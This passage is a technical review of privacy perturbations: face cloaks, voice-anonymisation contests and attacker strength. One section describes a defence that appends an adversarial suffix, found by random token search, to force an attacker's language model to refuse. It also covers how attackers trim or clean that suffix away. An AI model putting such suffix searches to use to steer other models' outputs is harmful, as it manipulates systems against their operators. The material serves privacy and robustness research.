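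The team also tried attackers who switched to another network. The April 2021 version of Fawkes failed against MagFace, a recent face-recognition network, but LowKey still worked. The team then tested LowKey on a version of OpenAI's CLIP, a general image model, that they had adapted to faces. LowKey raised that network's error rate only from 8% to 16%.

These results show that cloaks can fail against models their designers didn't target. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also present them as evidence that a tracker can just wait for better models, but MagFace came out a month before the version of Fawkes it defeated, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. A separate test with ordinary images is better evidence that later models can overcome older perturbations. The team perturbed images to fool four networks that were current in 2015. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of the perturbed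 images correctly, and one from October 2020 classified 57% correctly, although accuracy on unperturbed images had risen only from 76% to 83%.

### Why a published photograph stays exposed

Shan and colleagues expected recognition systems to improve and cloaks to "evolve over time to keep pace". Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explain why an improved cloak can't protect photographs already online. Once a photograph has been copied by a tracker, its cloak is fixed, but the tracker can run every later model on the copy. If a new cloak defeats the tracker's current model, the tracker can ignore new photographs and use the old ones, because a face often stays recognisable for a decade or more.

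One test used a network that the newer version of Fawkes, a tool that cloaks photographs against facial recognition, fooled every time. When half of a user's photographs had the older version's cloak and half had the newer one, the network's error rate was only 6%. A single uncloaked photograph also greatly weakened the cloaks. Many people had uncloaked photographs online before any cloaking tool was released, so even a perfect cloak would come too late for them.

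The same problem affects any filter whose output an attacker can store. A company can send every phone a better filter, but the update doesn't protect representations already in a leaked server log. A filter whose output is independent of the attribute doesn't have this problem.

Later studies have tried to restore what altered photographs hide. *PrivacyProber* (Rot, Peer and Štruc, 2022) applied a recovery method to several filters for gender, age and ethnicity, using three public face datasets. It recovered a considerable amount of the suppressed information from every filter, though some filters resisted much better than others. *GAN-Invert* (Kashyap and Ali, 2026) trained an image generator on pairs of original and protected photographs. It reports accurate reconstructions for all ten methods attacked, including some that hide identity with computer-generated make-up.

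Kashyap and Ali's experiments don't establish their conclusion that any filter that changes an image only slightly is inherently reversible. If photographs from two groups differed only in that one patch was four brightness levels lighter in one group, a filter could remove the difference by giving the patch the same brightness in every photograph. No pixel would change by more than four levels. However, race and identity affect the whole face, so a small change is unlikely to remove them.

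### A suffix that makes a language model refuse

Language models can guess a person's age, sex or home city from ordinary comments online. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend against this by rewriting the comment to remove clues and by adding a short suffix that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. The suffix leaves the comment itself unchanged, so it belongs to the perturbation family. It is found by random search, without gradients.

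1. Start with a handwritten suffix, and measure how likely the model is to begin its reply with "I".
2. Replace a few tokens at random, and keep the new suffix if it makes "I" more likely. Repeat until the probability reaches 80%.
3. Continue in the same way until the next word is likely to be "cannot" or "apologize".

The search needs the model's probabilities for each word, so Yan and colleagues used it only on models they could run themselves. They then tested two attackers who suspected a suffix. One cut between 8 and 64 characters from the end of the text, and the other asked GPT-4o to remove anything that looked out of place. The table shows how often the model correctly inferred the attribute from a set of synthetic comments.

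| Text given to the attacker's model | Llama2-7B-Chat | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original comment | 53.71% | 57.14% |
| With suffix | 1.71% | 0% |
| With suffix, end trimmed | 27.43% | 0.76% |
| With suffix, cleaned by GPT-4o | 23.62% | 33.90% |

Yan and colleagues describe the remaining protection as robust because the better attack on each model was still much less accurate than inference from the original comment. But neither attack removed the suffix reliably. An attacker who worked out where the suffix began could delete all of it and recover both the original comment and the original accuracy.

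The attackers all used existing language models with fixed weights, and the suffix works by making those models refuse. An attacker could train a model on comments with suffixes until it stopped refusing, or train a small classifier that doesn't refuse. The near-zero scores also exaggerate the protection, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Yan and colleagues calculate that an attacker who guesses at random after each refusal would be right about 14% of the time on both models.

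Qwen2.5 kept answering despite the suffix, but searching for a suffix that leads it to a chosen wrong answer reduced its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%. If the attribute has only two values, an attacker who knows about the method can reverse the answer, as with the mirrored points.

The rewriting part of the defence does remove information. Without any suffix, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the same comments from 71.2% to between 26.7% and 28.4%. The suffix lowered the Llama models' accuracy much more, but the effect of rewriting doesn't depend on the attacker's model refusing.

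### Noise on recordings the attacker will use for comparison

A voice anonymiser replaces the speaker's voice with another. An attacker tries to identify the speaker by comparing the anonymised recording with reference recordings of known people, and first passes the reference recordings through the same anonymiser to make the comparison more accurate. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (Panariello, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that adds noise to the reference recordings, for example before a user posts them on social media, but not to the anonymised recording.

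The two anonymisers tested, B4 and B5, convert each short slice of speech into a code from a fixed list. The defender has the anonymiser's weights and uses gradients to find noise that, when added to a recording, changes the codes of as many slices as possible. The search stops when 95% of the codes have changed, or after 700 steps. People can still understand the noisy recording, but after anonymisation it is largely unintelligible and of little use for comparison.

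The noise was tested against the standard attackers from the 2024 and 2026 editions of a voice-anonymisation contest. The table gives equal error rates (50% is chance) and the share of words a speech recogniser got wrong in the reference recordings before anonymisation.

| Anonymiser and noise limit | 2024 attacker | 2026 attacker | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4, no noise | 30.3% | 14.3% | 1.9% |
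| B4, limit 0.1 | 41.2% | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| B4, limit 0.3 | 46.7% | 44.5% | 7.0% |
| B4, no limit | 47.5% | 45.1% | 29.6% |
| B5, no noise | 34.3% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| B5, limit 0.1 | 41.9% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| B5, limit 0.3 | 45.2% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| B5, no limit | 46.3% | 46.6% | 2.6% |

Both attackers had adapted to the anonymiser by training on anonymised speech, but neither had trained on speech with the added noise. They were therefore frozen attackers against this defence, and the results near 50% don't show what a retrained attacker could do.

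Panariello and colleagues tested attackers who first try to clean the reference recordings, using B4 and the 2026 attacker. Two cleaning methods reduced the error rate to between 20% and 22%. A third, DAP, which uses a model trained on speech with adversarial noise, almost completely cancelled the protection unless the noise had no limit. The paper's claim that the improvement persists against attackers who try to remove the noise therefore doesn't hold for the versions that best preserve the recording.

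The method can protect anonymised recordings that are already public, whereas a face cloak can't protect old photographs. But it works only if the attacker has no clean recording of the same person, and a user can't add noise to copies that others have already saved.

### Attackers who don't adapt

These defences take little computation, and most need no cooperation from the service that receives the data. AttriGuard took about nine seconds to find the changes for one user, whereas the computing time for an exact defence against the best possible attacker would grow exponentially with the number of apps. Yan and colleagues found that a suffix made for one comment often works on others. Many real attackers probably run a standard model on everything they collect, and a perturbation can prevent a large share of their correct guesses. Panariello and colleagues add that even an attacker who knows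 how to remove the noise must spend computation on removing it.

A company that scans faces at scale may lose little by adapting to cloaks, even if few people use them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined an accurate network with one that resists cloaks, and ran the second only when the first was unsure. Fewer than 2% of uncloaked photographs needed both networks, and the combined system was at least as accurate on uncloaked photographs as the first network alone.

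People may also take more risks because they trust the protection. Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that some users posted photos they would otherwise have kept offline.

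## Voice anonymisation contests with attackers who know the system

Teams that design a filter usually also choose the attackers who test it, but speech researchers have separated the two jobs. A group of European and Asian research institutes has run the VoicePrivacy Challenge every two years since 2020. Teams submit programs that disguise a speaker's voice, and the organisers set the attack. In a separate contest that began in late 2024, other teams competed to break seven of these programs.

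### Changing the voice and keeping the words

A call centre may want another company to transcribe its calls and measure callers' emotions without learning who called. The 2024 challenge (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked for programs that hide the speaker's identity, the sensitive attribute, by changing the voice in a recording while keeping the words and emotion. Each program had to either choose the new voice separately for each recording, using fresh random numbers, or give everyone the same voice.

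B5, one of six baseline systems that the organisers supplied, works in four steps.

1. A speech-recognition network converts the recording into a series of codes from a fixed list, which describe the sounds spoken.
2. A second program measures the pitch of the voice from moment to moment.
3. The system picks one of 247 other speakers.
4. A speech synthesiser combines the codes, the pitch and the new speaker's vector into a recording.

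Most systems replace the speaker vector, on the assumption that this is enough because the vector holds most of the speaker's identity. But the codes and the pitch still come from the original speaker. B5 limits the codes to a fixed list to remove personal detail from them.

T8-1, a system from Johns Hopkins University, keeps far less of the recording. It transcribes the speech, and a synthesiser reads the transcript aloud in another voice.

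### What the attacker has

The attacker uses a speaker-recognition network to compare the embedding of an anonymised recording with the embeddings of reference recordings of known people, which the organisers call enrolment recordings.

The organisers define three attackers. An ignorant attacker compares the anonymised recording with the original enrolment recordings. A lazy-informed attacker first anonymises the enrolment recordings with the same system. A semi-informed attacker also anonymises a large training set and retrains the network on it. *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2025) gives the equal error rates (EERs) of all three against the strongest baselines, where 50% is chance.

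| Attacker | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 47.4% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Lazy-informed | 45.7% | 49.5% | 48.7% |
| Semi-informed | 27.3% | 30.3% | 34.3% |

The first two attackers are frozen, and they performed close to chance. The 2020 challenge reported results for all three, but since 2022 the official ranking has used only the semi-informed attacker.

This attacker is given as much knowledge of the filter as a white-box attacker. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023), Pierre Champion's doctoral thesis, defines knowledge of a voice converter as having the model and its weights. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) withholds only the random numbers that the system draws for each recording. Champion's thesis also defines a fully informed attacker, who has those numbers too. But the official attacker uses the anonymiser only to produce training data, as in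 the basic retraining attack. It doesn't compute gradients through the anonymiser or look at its internal layers, so much of what the weights make possible goes unused.

### The 2024 challenge

Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems. Each team anonymised 104,014 recordings of 921 people reading audiobooks. The organisers retrained the attacker on the anonymised recordings, then tested it on recordings of 40 other people. A speech recogniser and an emotion recogniser, both trained on ordinary speech, measured how well the words and emotion had survived.

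| System | What it does | EER | Words wrong | Emotion recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original speech | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| T9 | Voice conversion | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| T10-2 | Separates and recombines codes | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| T8-5 | Random mix of T8-1 and voice conversion | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| T8-1 | Text, then synthesis | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

Six systems reached the top category, an equal error rate of at least 40%. The attacker came closest to chance on T8-1, but emotion recognition on that system's output was little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions. *The VoicePrivacy 2022 challenge* (2024) had already found that speech recognition followed by synthesis gives more privacy, while voice conversion preserves more of the recording's usefulness.

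A faulty test made T10-2 appear to escape this trade-off. The team hadn't anonymised its training data as the rules required, so the official attacker learned from unsuitable examples. In the results of Bakari and colleagues, the retrained attacker had an EER of 40.8% against T10-2, while the ignorant attacker, who made no adjustment, had 36.2%. Retraining on the right data should help an attacker, so when a retrained attacker does worse than one that wasn't retrained, the evaluator should suspect the data before crediting the filter.

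### Eleven teams against seven systems

*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which other people designed the attacks. The targets were the baselines B3, B4 and B5 and four of the systems in the top category. Contestants received the training and enrolment recordings in original and anonymised form and a description of each system, but they received code only for the baselines. Eleven teams made 55 submissions, and the best attacks lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative reduction of 25% to 44%.

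One team, A.20, had the best attack on six of the seven systems. In outline, it worked like this.

1. Take a network that already recognises speakers in ordinary recordings.
2. Feed it additional features from WavLM, a large network pretrained on unlabelled speech.
3. Adapt it to one anonymiser by training a small set of added weights on that anonymiser's output, with the true speakers as labels.
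4. Compare the embeddings of the anonymised recording and the anonymised enrolment recordings.

*Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference* (2024) describes the best attack on T8-5, which came from another team. The attack was trained on a mix of original and anonymised speech and lowered the EER by 14.7 points.

*VoxATtack* (Aloradi, Gaznepoglu and colleagues, 2025) lists the results for each system. The last column adds the lowest EER that Bakari and colleagues reached after the contest.

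| System | Official attacker | Best attack in the contest | Bakari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3% | 20.5% | 17.4% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 25.5% | 22.5% |
| T8-5 | 41.3% | 24.9% | 22.8% |
| T10-2 | 40.6% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| T12-5 | 42.8% | 25.5% | 23.9% |
| T25-1 | 42.1% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

The organisers have described the remaining protection inconsistently. In 2025 they wrote that the best systems still gave moderate protection, with EERs above 25%. In their 2026 paper they put the EERs at 20% or more in one passage and less than 20% in another. According to the table, the best contest attacks on the four team systems had EERs between 22.6% and 27.7%, so "20% or more" is correct for all four, but only T12-5 and T25-1 were above 25%. The later attacks have pushed all seven systems below 25%.

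With an EER of 25%, an attacker who compares an anonymised recording with 1,000 candidates at the equal-error threshold would keep the true speaker three times out of four, together with about 250 other people. That shortlist is useful to an attacker who also knows the caller's city or employer.

Much of the improvement came from training the attackers more carefully. Aloradi and colleagues used the same type of network as the official attacker but trained it with different settings, which lowered the EER against T12-5, averaged over two test sets, from 43.2% to 29.1%. Bakari and colleagues found that the official training procedure didn't converge properly, and fixed this with a smaller learning rate and twice as many passes through the data.

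T12-5, which is B5 with a smoother pitch curve, shows how testing against a weak attacker can mislead a designer. The smoothing raised the EER by 8.5 points against the official attacker. But both systems had an EER of 25.5% against the best attack in the contest, so the smoothing had not removed any information that a stronger attacker needed.

### Rhythm, accent and the words themselves

Replacing the speaker vector mostly changes timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different on the same note. People also differ in rhythm, intonation and accent. To train an attacker on these traits, Bakari and colleagues converted more than a million recordings into the voices of 99 other people, using a converter that preserves the original timing. They then trained the speech model WavLM to identify the original speaker. Because the conversion had removed most of the original timbre, the model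 had to use the speaker traits that remained.

Against B4, this lowered the EER of a lazy-informed attacker from 44.5% to 32.0%. A version trained on converted audiobooks reached 28.1% as an ignorant attacker, without using B4 at all. That is slightly lower than the official attacker's EER after retraining on B4's output. This attack depended less on access to the anonymiser than on knowledge of what anonymisers tend to fail to remove.

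The special training made almost no difference once the attacker could retrain on B4's output (14.8%, compared with 14.5% for a WavLM attacker trained on ordinary speech), probably because retraining teaches a network to use the same traits. Bakari and colleagues acknowledge that some timbre may have survived their conversion, so the results don't isolate rhythm or accent.

*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026) describes two baselines, BM2 and BM3, that transcribe the speech and synthesise it again. BM2 also passes on information about the original pitch, loudness and duration of each sound, while BM3 estimates these from the transcript. Averaged over French, Spanish, English and German, the attacker's equal error rate (EER) was 11.8% for BM2 and 40.5% for BM3. In this pair, keeping the speaker's delivery lowered the EER by almost 29 points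 and helped the emotion recogniser only a little, as it was right 29.0% of the time for BM2 and 24.8% for BM3.

Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Leakage Through Accent Cues in Voice Anonymisation*, looked at accent separately. They ran a classifier for 13 English accents on recordings of 130 people. It was right for 57% of the original recordings, 28% after B4, 10% after B3 and 8% after B5, which is the level of guessing. B4 protected some groups much less than others: the classifier still recognised 62% of the recordings with an accent from England, but only 2% of those with a Malaysian or Singaporean one. (It had also struggled with those two accents in the original recordings.)

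B5's 8% looks like complete removal. But the classifier was a frozen attacker, and a retrained one might still succeed.

An attacker can also identify speakers by their words. VoxATtack, by Aloradi and colleagues, combines a speaker-recognition network with BERT, a language model applied to the transcript. Adding the text lowered the EER by 0.7 points (B4) to 3.3 points (T8-5). An attacker using the transcript alone had an EER of 35.8%, which was better than the official attacker's result on any of the four team systems.

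T8-1's output preserves more than 96% of the words, so the same text attack should work on it about as well, even though it scored 49.5% against the official attacker. The test data exaggerate the problem, because the speakers were reading audiobooks and two recordings by one person may share a topic. Ordinary conversation would contain different clues, such as filler words and favourite phrases, and the experiment doesn't measure how revealing those are.

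The contest rules explain why these traits survive. A system must keep the words, so anything they reveal is what Stadler and colleagues call fundamental leakage. It must also keep the emotion, which listeners hear partly in pitch, loudness and timing, and the 2022 rules required intonation as well. Neither set of rules requires a system to keep accent or speaking rhythm, but a designer gets no direct credit for removing them, and a converter that works through a recording moment by moment copies them by default.

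Designers can remove some accent information without losing the words. Bakari and colleagues replaced B4's last stage with one that also receives the written text, which pushes pronunciation towards a standard form. Accent recognition fell from 28% to 18%, but they also changed the synthesiser, so it is unclear how much the text contributed.

### The 2026 attacker

For the 2026 challenge, the organisers adopted a much stronger official attacker, which Panariello and colleagues later used to test their added noise. It starts from WavLM, a model pretrained on 94,000 hours of ordinary speech. The organisers trained it further on about 9,000 hours of speech that seven voice converters had produced from recordings of 1,172 people. Several 2024 entries were built on two of those converters. Each team then fine-tunes the attacker on the output of its own anonymiser.

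The evaluation plan appeared in March 2026, before teams submitted their systems, so its results are for the baselines.

| System | EER, 2024 attacker | EER, 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| B3 | 27.3% | 16.9% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 14.3% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 21.3% |

B2, which shifts the resonances of the voice without a neural network, already gave little protection against the 2024 attacker. *DarkStream* (2025) reports B2's EER under that attacker as 6.0%, and the 2026 attacker lowered it to 4.7%.

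The two columns aren't strictly comparable. In 2024 the attacker compared women only with women and men only with men, while the 2026 test also includes mixed pairs, which are easier to tell apart if the anonymiser leaves any trace of the speaker's sex. This difference can explain only a small part of the fall, because Bakari and colleagues attacked the same three systems with WavLM in the older, same-sex test and got EERs of 17.4%, 14.5% and 22.5%, within about a point of the 2026 figures.

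These systems did not change between the two tests, but the stronger attacker changed their ranking as well as their scores. B4 looked safer than B3 under the 2024 attacker but less safe under the 2026 one. B4 and B5 both passed the 30% threshold in 2024, whereas only B5 passes even the 20% threshold against the 2026 attacker.

### What an average error rate hides

The EER is an average over speakers and recordings at a single threshold, so it can look acceptable while some people have almost no protection. T17, a system from the 2024 challenge, had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men.

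T8-5 probably hides a wider gap. For each recording, it chooses at random between the text-only system T8-1 and a voice converter, in proportions of 40 to 60. The published description leaves some doubt about which share is which, but the emotion scores settle it. T8-1 scored 31% and the mixture 47%. If only 40% of recordings had gone through the converter, those would have needed a score of about 72%, slightly higher than original speech. So most recordings must have gone through the converter, and systems of that type typically have an EER of 10% or less by themselves. Suppose the converted recordings have an EER of 10%, the synthesised ones are at chance, and one threshold suits both. The mixture then has an EER of

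0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%,

close to the 24.9% that the best contest attack achieved. A user of T8-5 may therefore have strong protection for some recordings and hardly any for the majority.

Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, measured the risk for each of 4,949 people. They tested three semi-informed attackers on speech anonymised with B3 and B5, using one, three or five recordings per person. An attempt succeeded if the person's own enrolment recordings were the closest match in a pool of candidates. Each person faced 55 attempts, with pools of 21 to 22,024 people.

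The attacker almost never linked most people from a single recording, but with five recordings (about 25 seconds of speech at this collection's average length) it linked most people in every attempt, including attempts with 22,024 candidates. Several recordings let the attacker average out what the anonymiser randomises, as repeated releases of a noisy representation do. The official EER tests one anonymised recording at a time, so it doesn't measure this effect.

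Dufour and colleagues then asked whether the same people were always at risk. For each of the 18 combinations of attacker, anonymiser and number of recordings, they listed the quarter of speakers who were easiest to link. Only five people were on all 18 lists, but 87% were on at least one. An operator therefore can't test for vulnerable speakers once and exclude them, because a different attacker would expose different people.

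Other researchers have proposed measures to replace or supplement the EER. Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, rank all the candidates by similarity to the anonymised recording and record the true speaker's rank. If the true speaker has a given rank with probability p among N candidates, observing that rank discloses log₂(N × p) bits about the speaker's identity. With B5 and 40 candidates, the true speaker ranked first 7.6% of the time, about three times as often as by chance, so a first-place rank discloses log₂(40 × 0.076) = 1.6 bits.

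Chandra and colleagues applied this to T8-5 and T10-2, which both have an EER of about 41% under the official attacker. The true speaker ranked first 4.6% of the time for T8-5 and 69.4% of the time for T10-2. This gap is weaker evidence about the EER than it seems. Chandra and colleagues suspect that T10's team never anonymised the enrolment recordings, which would make a fair comparison with the anonymised ones impossible. Their own test pooled both kinds, so the 69.4% may include unprotected recordings that matched each other.

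Šterns, Drossos and colleagues (2026) calculated the disclosure for each recording and found that systems with an EER of 48% can still disclose one bit in the worst case. One bit doubles the attacker's chance of naming the speaker, for example from 2.5% to 5% with 40 candidates, so this worst case is mild.

A better measure doesn't make up for a weak attack. In *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation*, Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues (2026) argue that any such score applies only to one combination of anonymiser, dataset and attacker. They suggest that researchers publish the raw similarity scores, so that others can calculate new measures for old systems without the recordings.

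### Separate teams for defence and attack

The contestants had reason to keep improving their attacks, whereas a team testing its own filter has little reason to continue once an attack fails. The contestants also attacked finished systems whose designers could no longer respond. They all used the same recordings, so comparing their results helps separate the quality of the attack from the quality of the filter. A single team studying T12-5 probably would not have discovered that T12-5's advantage over B5 disappears under a better attacker.

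The contest still didn't produce the strongest attack. Within months, Bakari and colleagues had beaten the winners on all seven systems. Contestants, unlike real attackers, could use only training data and models from an approved list. The organisers ruled that one text-only attack broke the rules because its team hadn't declared the language model it used.

The contest also didn't fully test white-box access. Contestants had many pairs of original and anonymised recordings from the four team systems, but not the systems' code or weights. The winning attacks on the baselines didn't depend on having code or weights. An attack that used an anonymiser's gradients might do better.

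The test data are also narrow. All the EERs in the English contests come from 40 people reading audiobooks in clean conditions, and only 29 of them have enrolment recordings, so a difference of a point or two between systems means little. The official ranking also covers only identity, so a system could do well while its output still revealed the speaker's sex, age or health.

Under the 2026 rules, defending teams again have access to the official attacker while they design their systems, and they may not change its architecture or settings. They can therefore tune a system until this attacker fails, as some evidently did in 2024. The organisers are collecting additional anonymised speech, in Mandarin and Japanese, for a future attacker contest.
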